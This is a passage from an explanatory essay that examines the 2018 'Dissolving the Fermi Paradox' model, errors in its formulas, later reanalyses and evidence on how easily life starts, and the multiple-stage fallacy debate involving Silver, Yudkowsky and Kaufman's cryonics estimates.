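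Rather than guess fl directly, Sandberg and colleagues start from a rate. They treat the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens now and then in a suitable medium, like a radioactive decay. The formula is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Here λ is the number of times life starts per unit of volume per year, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, and t is the available time in years. Their product is the expected number of times life starts on the planet. The formula converts that number into fl, the chance that life starts at least once, just as 1 − e^(−N) did for civilizations. fl is effectively 1 whether the expected number is 100 or a trillion.

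Each of the three inputs is uncertain.

- The time t could be anywhere from 10 million years to 10 billion. Life might be able to start only during some rare upheaval in a planet's geology, or at any time while the planet is habitable. That is three orders of magnitude.
- The volume V could be an ocean, or it could be thin films of material near hot springs, or pockets of brine in floating ice. The necessary ingredients may also have to be far more concentrated than usual. Sandberg and colleagues allow at least 20 orders of magnitude.
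- The rate λ is by far the most uncertain. Their upper limit is the rate at which bacteria divide, per volume of bacteria, which they regard as extremely conservative. They know of no comparable lower limit.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a puzzle about proteins to illustrate how low λ might go. A protein is a long chain that has to fold into one particular shape. In the 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal considered how long a chain would take to find its shape by trying possibilities at random. A protein of moderate size would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected chains that are easy to fold. Before life began, there was no evolution to do this, so a molecule that had to assemble by luck might have faced similar odds, unless some unknown process made it easier.

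Odds like these are extremely sensitive to the size of the molecule. Suppose, for illustration, that life needs one exact sequence written in an alphabet of four chemical letters. A random string has about one chance in 10^12 of matching the sequence if it has 20 letters, and about one chance in 10^120 if it has 200. A tenfold uncertainty in the length therefore makes the odds uncertain by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Chemists don't know how long the shortest workable sequence is, or how many different sequences would work.

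Even after life starts, it may never become complex. All known life uses nearly the same genetic system, which has barely changed in some 10^40 cell divisions. Many biologists think a simpler system based on RNA came before it, but Sandberg points out that nothing guarantees that transition. A planet could fill up with organisms whose genetic system is too rigid to produce anything complex, or that evolve so slowly that the planet's star dies first. The paper therefore defines fl as the fraction of planets that develop life capable of evolving much further, which is another reason for its wide range.

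Sandberg and colleagues put the total uncertainty about λVt at 200 orders of magnitude or more. They represented it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, and used a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the middle, which here spans 200 orders of magnitude. They had no firm basis for placing the middle, so they chose one start of life per suitable planet, a high value that makes their case harder to prove.

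With a curve this wide, fl lands between 1% and 95% in only about 2% of draws. In nearly half of the rest, practically every suitable planet gets life, and in the others practically none do. So the model of fl is nearly the same as Alexander's coin. The main dispute about the paper is whether a range this wide is justified.

### What the simulation found

| | Resampled guesses | Authors' own ranges |
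|---|---|---|
| Mean N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below 10^-10 | 10% | 38% |

Multiplying the medians of the seven factors gives about 2,000 civilizations, so using only the middle of each range would have missed the possibility of an empty galaxy. The mean is even higher, at 27 million, because in some draws civilizations last for billions of years.

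To see how much depends on fl, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six factors at the most optimistic values in the literature. N is then below 1 in 41% of draws and below 10^-10 in 32%. On those assumptions, the galaxy is empty only if life starts on fewer than about one suitable planet in several hundred billion. That threshold is less than a quarter of a standard deviation below the middle of their curve.

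The conclusion depends far more on the width of the curve than on where its middle is. If the typical rate were ten billion times higher, so that life started about once a year on a habitable planet, the chance that N is below 1 would fall only from 52% to about 45%.

Lonnie Chrisman and colleagues at the modelling software company Lumina rebuilt the simulation and roughly reproduced these results. They found a 48% chance that N is below 1, compared with the paper's 52%, and a median of 1.8. They couldn't explain the discrepancy, even after reading the paper's code. They probably entered the spread as 50 units of the natural logarithm, which is about 22 orders of magnitude, instead of 50 orders of magnitude. A narrower curve leaves less probability at low values, and a direct calculation with 50 orders of magnitude gives about 52%. Cutting the spread by more than half lowers the figure by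 only four percentage points, which is mildly reassuring.

The simulation also treats the factors as uncorrelated. Life might spread between neighbouring planets, or a gamma-ray burst might sterilize many at once, and either would link the planets' fates. Sandberg and colleagues tested both in a supplement and found a modest effect.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord say their result doesn't show that humanity is alone. They call it "a statement about our state of knowledge, rather than a new measurement", and Sandberg readily describes the exercise as armchair astrobiology. The percentages describe how confident a well-informed person should be before looking at the sky.

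The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier made a similar argument from a more abstract starting point. He assumed that the average distance between civilizations was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of the galaxy from the radius of the observable universe, and there is no limit to how many lie beyond. So if our nearest neighbours aren't in this galaxy, they are almost certainly beyond the observable universe. But this conclusion depends on assuming an unlimited range. Sandberg and colleagues needed a range of only tens or hundreds of orders of magnitude, and they at least give chemical reasons for it.

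### Updating on the silence

So far the model ignores the fact that nobody has found any aliens. To include it, Sandberg and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

Pr(N | nothing seen) = Pr(nothing seen | N) × Pr(N) / Pr(nothing seen)

In a simulation, this means weighting each draw by the chance that people would have seen no sign of aliens if that draw were true. Draws with crowded galaxies therefore count for less than draws with empty ones.

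How much silence changes the probabilities depends on how good the search was. In Alexander's coin example, if people would certainly have noticed ten billion civilizations, silence raises the probability of tails from 50% to 100%. If they had only a 10% chance of noticing, it rises to about 53%.

Sandberg and colleagues tried four descriptions of what people have observed.

| Observation | N below 1 | N below 10^-10 | Median fl | Median L (years) |
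|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 18 parsecs (59 light-years) | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| None using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
| None has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1,000,000 |

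Searching 1,000 stars and finding nothing changes the estimate very little, because it rules out only an extremely crowded galaxy. If a galaxy of 100 billion stars had a million civilizations, one star in 100,000 would have one, and a search of 1,000 stars would still find nothing 99% of the time.

The formula for civilizations within a certain distance contains a mistake. Sandberg and colleagues print the chance of seeing nothing as

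1 − e^(−4π(N/V)d³/3)

where V is now the volume of the galaxy and d is the distance within which people would have noticed a civilization. The volume of a sphere of radius d is 4πd³/3, and multiplying it by N/V gives the expected number of civilizations inside the sphere. The chance that the sphere is empty is e to the power of minus that number. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that somebody is inside, so the printed formula is the probability of detection. Setting N to zero makes the error obvious, since the formula then gives no chance at all of seeing nothing in a galaxy with nobody in it.

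The error is probably only in the printed text. If the simulation had used the printed formula, the silence would have made crowded galaxies more likely. Instead, the mean of N falls, as it should, from 27 million to 78,000.

The galaxy survey looked for civilizations that capture most of the light of their galaxy's stars, and found none that used more than 85% of it. Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50% chance that such engineering is possible, and that 1% of civilizations achieve it if so. The printed formula is wrong here too. Chrisman and colleagues point out that it doesn't contain N, so it would give every draw the same weight and change nothing. A supplement gives a more plausible version. The 66% still makes sense. If such engineering is possible, 100,000 galaxies with even a modest number of civilizations each would contain many examples. Finding none roughly halves the weight of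 the crowded draws, which by itself would raise 52% to about 68%.

### The settlement argument

The largest change comes from the absence of alien settlers. Spreading across the galaxy would take around ten million years by most estimates, even at modest speeds. The galaxy is roughly a thousand times older than that, so a civilization that set out early enough would have arrived long ago.

In the model, this eliminates nearly every draw in which life starts easily. If fl is 1 and every other factor is at the bottom of its range, a new civilization still appears about once every ten million years, or a thousand times in ten billion years. Sandberg says the argument holds even if 99% of civilizations stay at home, which in this worst case would leave ten that venture out.

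The printed settlement formula doesn't produce the 99.6%, however. Its second term keeps the chance of seeing no settlers above two thirds no matter how many civilizations arise, so 52% could rise to 62% at most. Chrisman and colleagues couldn't reproduce the shape of the settlement result either. The formula's first term does give a very strong update when used alone, so the published figure probably comes from one of the other versions in the supplement. Still, 99.6% and 85% are the top ends of the ranges in the paper's conclusion, and readers can't check them from the printed formula.

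All four updates also assume that people would have recognized what they were looking for. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that systematic failure, for example because advanced civilizations are impossible to notice, would have to be very probable to overturn their results. Still, an even chance that people would have missed a settled galaxy would lower the strongest result from 99.6% to about 68%.

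### Why fl falls so much more than L

Some step between lifeless chemistry and a civilization visible across the galaxy must be very improbable, or we would see many of them. This step is called the Great Filter. If it comes early, for example at the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it comes late, most civilizations die before they spread, and humanity probably will too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore argues that we should hope not to find alien life, because its existence would suggest that the early steps are easy.

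In the paper's updates, the median of fl falls by a factor of 7 to 10^37, while the median of L falls by a factor of at most about 2. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is more likely to be in the past, and that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

Suppose, for example, that fl is either 1 or 10^-40 and L is either 1,000 or 1,000,000 years, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that the other factors make N equal to 1 when fl is 1 and L is 1,000. If people then learn that N is far below 1, they can rule out both combinations with fl = 1, since even the shorter lifetime makes N equal to 1. They are now certain that fl is 10^-40, because only fl had a range wide enough to explain the empty sky, but the two values of L remain equally likely.

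The huge drops in the median of fl look more dramatic than they are. Because fl is nearly always close to 0 or 1, its median sits at the edge between the two groups, and a small shift in probability can lower it a long way. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars lowers the median from 0.64 to 0.09 but shifts only about one percentage point of probability. In the settlement case, the half of the distribution where life arises easily disappears almost entirely, and the new median is near the middle of the remaining half.

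The settlement result is also weaker evidence about L than it appears. Its formula depends on N divided by L, which is the rate at which civilizations arise, so L cancels out. The median of L therefore stays at exactly a million years whatever people observe. This amounts to assuming that a civilization lasting 1,000 years is as likely to settle the galaxy as one lasting a billion. But a late filter would mean that civilizations die before settling anything, so this update can't count as evidence against such a filter. The other three updates use N itself, and L falls a little in those.

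Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, so that it no longer exceeded the uncertainty about L. It would also change if fc, the chance that an intelligent species develops detectable technology, turned out to be as uncertain as fl. Sandberg warns that even if neither happens, having already passed a filter wouldn't make humanity safe.

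## Objections to the 2018 paper and later evidence

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord multiplied ranges, without making new observations, to get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This is why *Oxford Study* (2018), a post on the Neurologica blog, puts the word "study" in quotation marks. Critics' most serious objection is that the three assumed an enormous spread for fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and that their result just reflects this assumption.

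### How much depends on the width

A simple test of this is to calculate the chance that life starts, on average, less than once per ten billion suitable planets. At a rate that low, a galaxy with ten billion such planets would probably have life on at most one of them. The table gives the chance of such a low rate for three widths of the curve and two positions of its middle. The paper used a width of 50 and a middle of one origin per planet.

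| Spread (standard deviation) | Middle at 1 origin per planet | Middle at 10^-20 origins per planet |
|---|---|---|
| 50 orders of magnitude | 42% | 58% |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 2.3% | 98% |
| 2 orders of magnitude | about 3 in 10 million | practically 100% |

The critics are right that the width of the range produces the paper's result. With the paper's middle value and a spread of 5, an empty galaxy becomes unlikely, and with a spread of 2 the Fermi paradox returns. But the last column shows that a narrow range doesn't imply a crowded galaxy unless the middle of the range is also known to be high.

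The 38% depends even more than the 52% on the spread assumed for fl. If we leave out fl and set the other six factors to the bottom of their ranges, N is still 10^-5, far above the 10^-10 that the paper treats as an empty observable universe, so only fl can bring N down to that level. Two later reruns of the model, one of them by Baak and Snoek, gave 26% instead of 38%. They probably used too narrow a spread, as Lumina seems to have done. A direct calculation gives about 27% for a spread of 22 orders of magnitude and 39% for the intended 50.

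The best argument for a wide range is that nobody knows enough to justify a narrow one. A spread of 5 means being about 95% sure of the rate to within ten orders of magnitude either way, and chemists have no theory of life's origin that would support this. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, writes that the product of fl, fi and fc is "not constrained from below". Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, suggest that life might require the chance assembly of one particular long RNA molecule, in which case fl could easily be under 10^-50. They don't think anyone can dismiss this possibility in advance.

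Critics answer that random assembly is only one way life might have started, and a very inefficient one. Early chemistry may have had catalysts that nobody has identified. The curve also gives a 16% chance of more than 10^50 origins of life per planet, and 10^50 is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. The arithmetic still works because fl can't exceed 1, but the curve doesn't describe anyone's beliefs about chemistry.

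The range on the rare side seems defensible, but the even odds between common and rare life are harder to defend because they come from an arbitrary choice of where to center the distribution.

### What the reanalyses changed

Chrisman and colleagues at Lumina consider the 2018 paper's range for fl, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, implausibly wide, and they tried less extreme assumptions. With fl fixed at 16%, the chance that N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, is below 1 is 17%. With a distribution for fl that averages about 9%, the chance is 23%. Most of this remaining chance comes from L, the time a civilization stays detectable, which can be as short as 100 years.

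They also tried the paper's other description of fl, which uses separate ranges for the available time, the volume of suitable material and the rate per cubic metre. That version gives 84%, because its range for the rate extends down to 10^-188. The paper's two descriptions of the same uncertainty therefore give results more than 30 percentage points apart.

A critic on an internet forum made larger changes, setting fl between 0.01 and 1, counting habitable moons as well as planets, and giving civilizations somewhat better prospects of becoming detectable. These changes lower the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to 6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to effectively zero. The lower limit of 0.01 relies on a 2002 analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who found that life's early start on Earth strongly favours a high fl. But *On the foundations of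 anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) reports that this finding came largely from their starting distribution, which accidentally favoured high values.

In another, more informative test, the critic treated fl like the other factors, as log-uniform over most of the published guesses. The chance of being alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%.

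The same critic looked up the lowest published guesses used in the paper's resampling and reported that four of the six that could be checked were wrong. One was an estimate for several factors combined, and its author had inferred it from the absence of alien probes, so using it to explain why we see no aliens would be circular. These errors weaken the resampling estimate of a 10% chance that the observable universe is empty, but they don't affect the 52% and 38%, which came from the paper's own ranges.

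### Other routes to life

The forum critic also objects that the 2018 model treats extra ways for life to start as extra uncertainty, when they should make life more likely. This uncertainty widens the range for fl, and because fl can't go above 1, the wider range mostly adds very low values.

Life needs only one route to work, so the remedy is to add the rates for different routes. If there were three independent routes, each as uncertain as the paper's single rate, all three rates would have to be below one in ten billion for life to be that rare. Each has a 42% chance of being that low, so the chance that all three are is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 7%.

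Sandberg and colleagues could reply that their rate already covers every route. The formula does, but they justify the rate's wide uncertainty largely by the odds against a suitable molecule assembling by chance, which are a problem for some routes but perhaps not for others. However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. If all of them need a long molecule that copies itself, they could all fail for the same reason, and the answer would be closer to 42% than to 7%.

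### Factors that rise and fall together

Verendel and Häggström studied a different assumption, that the factors are independent. They split the path to a civilization visible across the universe into three probabilities: r, that a planet develops primitive life; s, that primitive life leads to a civilization like ours; and q, that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. Because we have seen no such visible civilization, r × s × q is probably tiny. They asked how finding primitive life elsewhere should change our estimate of q, which they treat as a guide to humanity's prospects.

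If the three are independent, the discovery is bad news, as Bostrom argued, because it means that r is probably not tiny, so s or q must be. But some universes may be better than others at producing complexity of every kind. Verendel and Häggström represent this by making r, s and q always equal. Finding life then raises the estimates of all three, including the expected value of q.

The good news in the second case is very limited. With Verendel and Häggström's figure of 10^22 planets, the silence still requires r × s × q to be around 10^-22 or less, so each of three equal factors can be at most about 5 in 100 million. By direct calculation, the expected value of q rises from about 2 in 10 billion to about 2 in 100 million. Verendel and Häggström find perfect correlation too extreme. They argue that nobody can say whether the discovery would be good or bad news without first taking a view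 on how the factors are related.

Sandberg and colleagues found that physical links between planets had a modest effect. Verendel and Häggström are concerned with links between successive steps, but these barely change the 2018 percentages either. If every factor in the model rose and fell together with fl, the chance that N is below 1 would be about 48% instead of 52%, because fl affects N so much more than the other factors do. In predictions about humanity's future, however, correlation can reverse the conclusion.

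### Other starting distributions

A **prior** is the probability distribution someone uses before taking a piece of evidence into account. Max Tegmark used a log-uniform prior with no lower limit. Verendel and Häggström also used a log-uniform prior, but they set a lower limit because the probabilities could not add up to 100% without one. They chose 10^-100, "somewhat arbitrarily".

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposed a prior that spreads probability evenly over ln(1 − ln P), where P is the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site. The prior allows P to be as low as 10^(-10^122), and it gives roughly as much weight to values between 10^-10 and 10^-100 as to those between 10^-100 and 10^-1000. Lacki reasoned that nobody knows how many conditions intelligence requires, and that each added condition multiplies P by another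 small number.

The priors differ greatly in how much weight they give to a probability below one in ten billion:

| Prior | Lower limit | Chance of a value below 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Log-uniform | 10^-30 | 67% |
| Log-uniform | 10^-100 | 90% |
| Log log | 10^-100 | 42% |
| Log log | 10^(-10^122) | 99% |

The uniform prior practically rules out a rare origin of life before anyone has examined the evidence, even though it looks neutral. The log-uniform and log log priors allow for rarity, but their results depend on the cutoff chosen. Lacki concludes that the log log prior somewhat favors our being isolated, but that we should not be confident of it. Since theory can't settle the choice of prior, evidence about the factors would be more useful.

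### Life's early start on Earth

The most important new evidence concerns fl. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) accounts for the selection effect that led Sandberg and colleagues to discount life's early start on Earth, and still finds odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions.

When life appears early enough, as it did here, his formula for the minimum odds is simple:

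odds = T / (2t)

T is the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. That gives 5.3 / 0.4, or about 13.

The factor of 2 reflects the selection effect. Suppose life and intelligence are both slow to arise. On the few planets where both appear within 5.3 billion years, life tends to come early because intelligence needs time to follow. Even so, life would appear within the first 0.2 billion years only about 8% of the time. If life instead arises quickly, it would nearly always appear by then, or about 13 times as often.

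The odds depend heavily on the date used, and are only 3.8 to 1 with the oldest microfossils, from 3.7 billion years ago. Kipping warns that the earlier date may not hold up. He also notes that Earth-like conditions could be rare, which would lower ne instead of fl.

The 2018 model gave easy and hard origins about even odds. Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 in favor of an easy origin would reduce the probability of a hard one from 50% to about 7%. We estimate that the chance that N is below 1 would then fall from 52% to roughly 16%, and the chance that it is below 10^-10 would fall from 38% to about 6%. With the microfossil date, these chances would be about 28% and 16%.

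This is a large change, but it doesn't narrow the range at the low end, where life rarely starts. Among planets where life did start in time, a rate of 10^-5 and a rate of 10^-100 predict the same pattern of dates, so the early start can't distinguish between them. Brewer and colleagues therefore conclude that the early start doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities. They also use a later date for the origin of life, 0.5 billion years after the Earth formed. In the simplest formula they discuss, the best-fitting rate makes that date only about three times as likely as an extremely low rate does. With a date of 0.2 billion years, the ratio rises to about eight, so much of the disagreement with Kipping is about the date.

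### Whether our existence is evidence

Other researchers argue that life on Earth is evidence for a high fl no matter when it began. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) argues that we should ask how likely life was to begin on Earth when the planet was still lifeless. Someone who sees a coin land heads ten times in a row can reasonably suspect that it has two heads, even though the tosses are over. On this basis, Whitmire finds odds of more than 10 to 1 that life begins easily.

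The coin example leaves out the selection effect. A closer analogy would be a friend who tosses thousands of coins in another room and shows us only one that landed heads. We would learn very little about the rest from it.

Brewer and colleagues get the same answer from a formal model. If a reasoner with a log-uniform prior counts only the fact that she exists somewhere, she becomes 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, which they consider absurdly strong. When they also treat her as a random pick from all the observers who exist, her existence favours only rates of life arising that make at least one observer likely somewhere.

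Baak and Snoek cite Whitmire's argument but use it to set a similarly modest limit. They discard every draw in which the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below 0.051, since the chance of even one would then be under 5%. This cuts the share of draws in which that number is below one from 26% to 2.4%.

The drop is less impressive than it looks, because after they discard everything below 0.051, only draws between 0.051 and 1 can count as "alone", a small part of a very wide range. By their own calculation, an expected number of 1 also gives only a 42% chance that anyone else exists. The cutoff also depends on counting only the observable universe. If space extends far beyond what we can see, life could be much rarer than the cutoff allows and still be likely to arise somewhere.

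### Intelligence and the "hard steps"

If life starts easily, the obvious alternative explanation for an empty galaxy is a low fi, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence. The usual argument for a very low fi is the "hard steps" model, which Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Humans appeared roughly 70–80% of the way through the time for which Earth can support complex life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the rare successes would tend to come late, as ours did.

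*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the delay. Complex cells, animals and humans may each have been unable to evolve until Earth's surface could support them, but needed no unusual luck after that. In that case, we evolved late because geological change was slow, which gives no reason to think intelligence is improbable.

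Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the history of life fits the hard-steps model quite well. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. The paper weakens one argument for a very low fi, but it doesn't claim to disprove hard steps or give a new range for fi. Even if Mills and colleagues are right, fi could still be low, because a planet that changed half as fast as Earth might become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved.

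### What survived

The reanalyses and later evidence give these results:

| Version of the model | N below 1 | N below the threshold for an empty observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper | 52% | 38% |
| Separate ranges for time, volume and rate | 84% | not reported |
| fl fixed at 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Forum critic's preferred values | 6% | about 0% |
| Draws that make humanity unlikely removed | 32% | 2.4% |
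| Kipping's 13 to 1 applied to the 2018 model | about 16% | about 6% |

The 38% figure has not held up and should not be quoted. It depends almost entirely on one assumed curve, and reasonable changes to that curve can reduce it to nearly zero. The estimated chance of an empty galaxy also varies widely, but it is still 6% in the least favorable reanalysis. At 6%, an empty galaxy would be mildly surprising but hardly a paradox, whereas someone who treated the 2,000 civilizations from the middle values of the 2018 ranges as certain would put the chance at e^(−2000).

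The paper's criticism of point estimates still holds, but its percentages do not. The same caution applies to newer simulations. Spahn and Teufl describe their own choices as arbitrary, "given the absence of any hard evidence for most of them", and sample from wide ranges because no single set of values could give a meaningful answer.

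## The 2016 dispute over long chains of probabilities

Critics of the 2018 paper argued mostly about how wide the range for one factor should be. Another objection, to forecasting a single event by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, is that the answer tends to come out too low. The best-known version of this objection dates from March 2016 and began with an election forecast.

### Silver's six stages

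In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". He argued that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying the six 50% chances gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

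By early January 2016 he had raised his estimate only to 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016). In March, after Trump had passed four of the six stages, traders on prediction markets (where people bet on future events) put Trump's chance at 74%. Trump won the Indiana primary in early May and became the presumptive nominee, according to On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016).

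One outcome can't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Silver made this point himself, but Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* also quotes him as saying "we didn't just get unlucky". He said the early forecasts were overconfident and were educated guesses not based on a statistical model. A decade later, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, he called his dismissal of Trump the biggest mistake of his career. He blamed the supposed lesson of 2012, when insurgent candidates surged in the polls and then faded, and political science research claiming that party elites usually get their way. Both rested on few cases, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972.

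Silver also suggested afterwards that 10–12% would have been a reasonable starting estimate. He counted six or eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, all of whom had lost. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, the chance of success after n failures in n attempts is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objected that such a number looks rigorous but isn't. He thought it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. Wang had simply followed the polls since January, and they had shown Trump ahead.

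None of these explanations mentions the multiplication.

### Yudkowsky's three faults

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the multiplication was the problem. He accepted that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable. But in March, with two stages left at 50% each, Silver's method implied a 25% chance for Trump, when his odds in the markets were 74%. Yudkowsky called the error the **multiple-stage fallacy**, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. The fallacy has since become a concern in AI forecasting. Joe Carlsmith took precautions against it in his six-step estimate of AI catastrophe, and critics have accused the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of committing it.

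Yudkowsky lists three faults, the most important of which is failing to update on the earlier stages. Each probability should be conditional on passing the stages before it, so a forecaster estimating the fifth probability has to imagine a world where Trump has already passed four stages, and consider what that implies about Trump.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 40%. Seen from the start, his chance at any given stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50%. Multiplying six of those gives Silver's 1.6%. But every stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong:

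| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones | Chance of passing every stage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% |

The right answer is 11%, seven times as high as 1.6%. Once Trump has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%. This is close to the market's 74% partly by luck, because other mixtures of strong and weak that also average 50% would give different figures. Trump's appeal to voters works like the single coin in Scott Alexander's example of the ten billion civilizations. It is one unknown fact that affects every stage, so the stages tend to succeed or fail together.

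Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule may not be enough, because people who imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds less than people who watch him do it.

The comparison with the market is a little unfair to Silver. A conditional probability given in advance averages over all the ways Trump could pass four stages, including narrowly, while the traders also knew how convincingly he had passed them. A forecaster could therefore have been right to give 25% as the conditional probability in August and still have said 74% in March. But Silver himself judged that he had been overconfident, which makes this charitable reading less likely.

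The next fault Yudkowsky identifies is ignoring alternative routes. Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the probability that all of them happen, which understates the probability of the outcome if it can also come about another way. A route with three steps at 50% each has a 12.5% chance of working. If two other routes each have an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.875 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 29%. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, although Trump lost Iowa and still won the nomination.

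The remaining fault is giving middling probabilities to every stage. People are reluctant to say 97%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, and the reluctance compounds:

| Probability given to each stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Multiplying ten stages at 80% each gives 11%. If the right figure for each is 95%, the answer should be 60%. Each estimate is only slightly too cautious, but the product makes the event look very unlikely. Splitting the stages more finely makes the error worse. If a single stage with an 80% chance is divided into ten equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of about 98% to leave the total unchanged. Few people will assign a probability that high ten times in a row, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason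 to list more stages.

The market's 74% implied a probability of roughly 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky remarked on how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market to support them. He said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others against it.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky linked to an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy, the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Its supporters had been multiplying factors for decades. In 1989, the magazine *Cryonics* published a thirteen-factor formula by the chemical engineer Dale Warren and presented it as an analogue of the Drake equation.

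Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, cited Warren's formula and listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody cares to revive him. He put the odds of revival at no better than 1 in 33, the threshold he had set in a footnote for signing up. He based that threshold on certain revival being worth about $10,000 a year to him and signing up costing about $300.

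In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), he answers the charges one at a time. He had used conditional probabilities, and had said so in another footnote to the original post. For instance, his figure for his cryonics company going out of business was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed.

He conceded that it is hard to update far enough when imagining that earlier steps have succeeded. He called this a real downside of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for it. For example, he thought running him as a computer simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

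A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would both go well. If both did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all the later failures less likely. Checking thirty steps for every explanation of this kind is daunting. The commenter seems right that Kaufman's footnote answered the charge that he had used the wrong kind of probability, but did not settle whether his values were right.

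Kaufman said he knew of no alternative routes that mattered. Doctors might revive the body instead of scanning the brain, but the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are toxic, and he put the probability of that route below 0.1%.

He admitted a mistake about middling probabilities in his first version, where several categories called "other" together came to a 75% chance of failure. He had corrected this in 2012. In response to the charge that he was a motivated sceptic, he said he had wanted cryonics to work and had set the threshold before building the model.

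The 2012 version also provides some evidence that a long list of stages can produce a high estimate if the person answering assigns high probabilities to them. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman asked a group on a bus home from New York 24 conditional questions. Everyone settled on an answer to each question before hearing the others'. The six totals he published, including his own, ranged from a 65% chance of success down to 1 in 1,500. The essayist gwern found that published multi-step estimates for cryonics usually come out below 10%, but one from 1989 ranged from 13% to 77%.

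The list also showed where the six disagreed. One person gave a 0% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything needed, and Kaufman gave 95%, largely because a neuroscientist had argued online that the damage to synapses was irreparable. With that person's 0%, Kaufman's total would have been about 1 in 75 instead of 1 in 1,500. Two people who compared only their totals of 65% and 0.07% would not learn that the damage to synapses was worth discussing.

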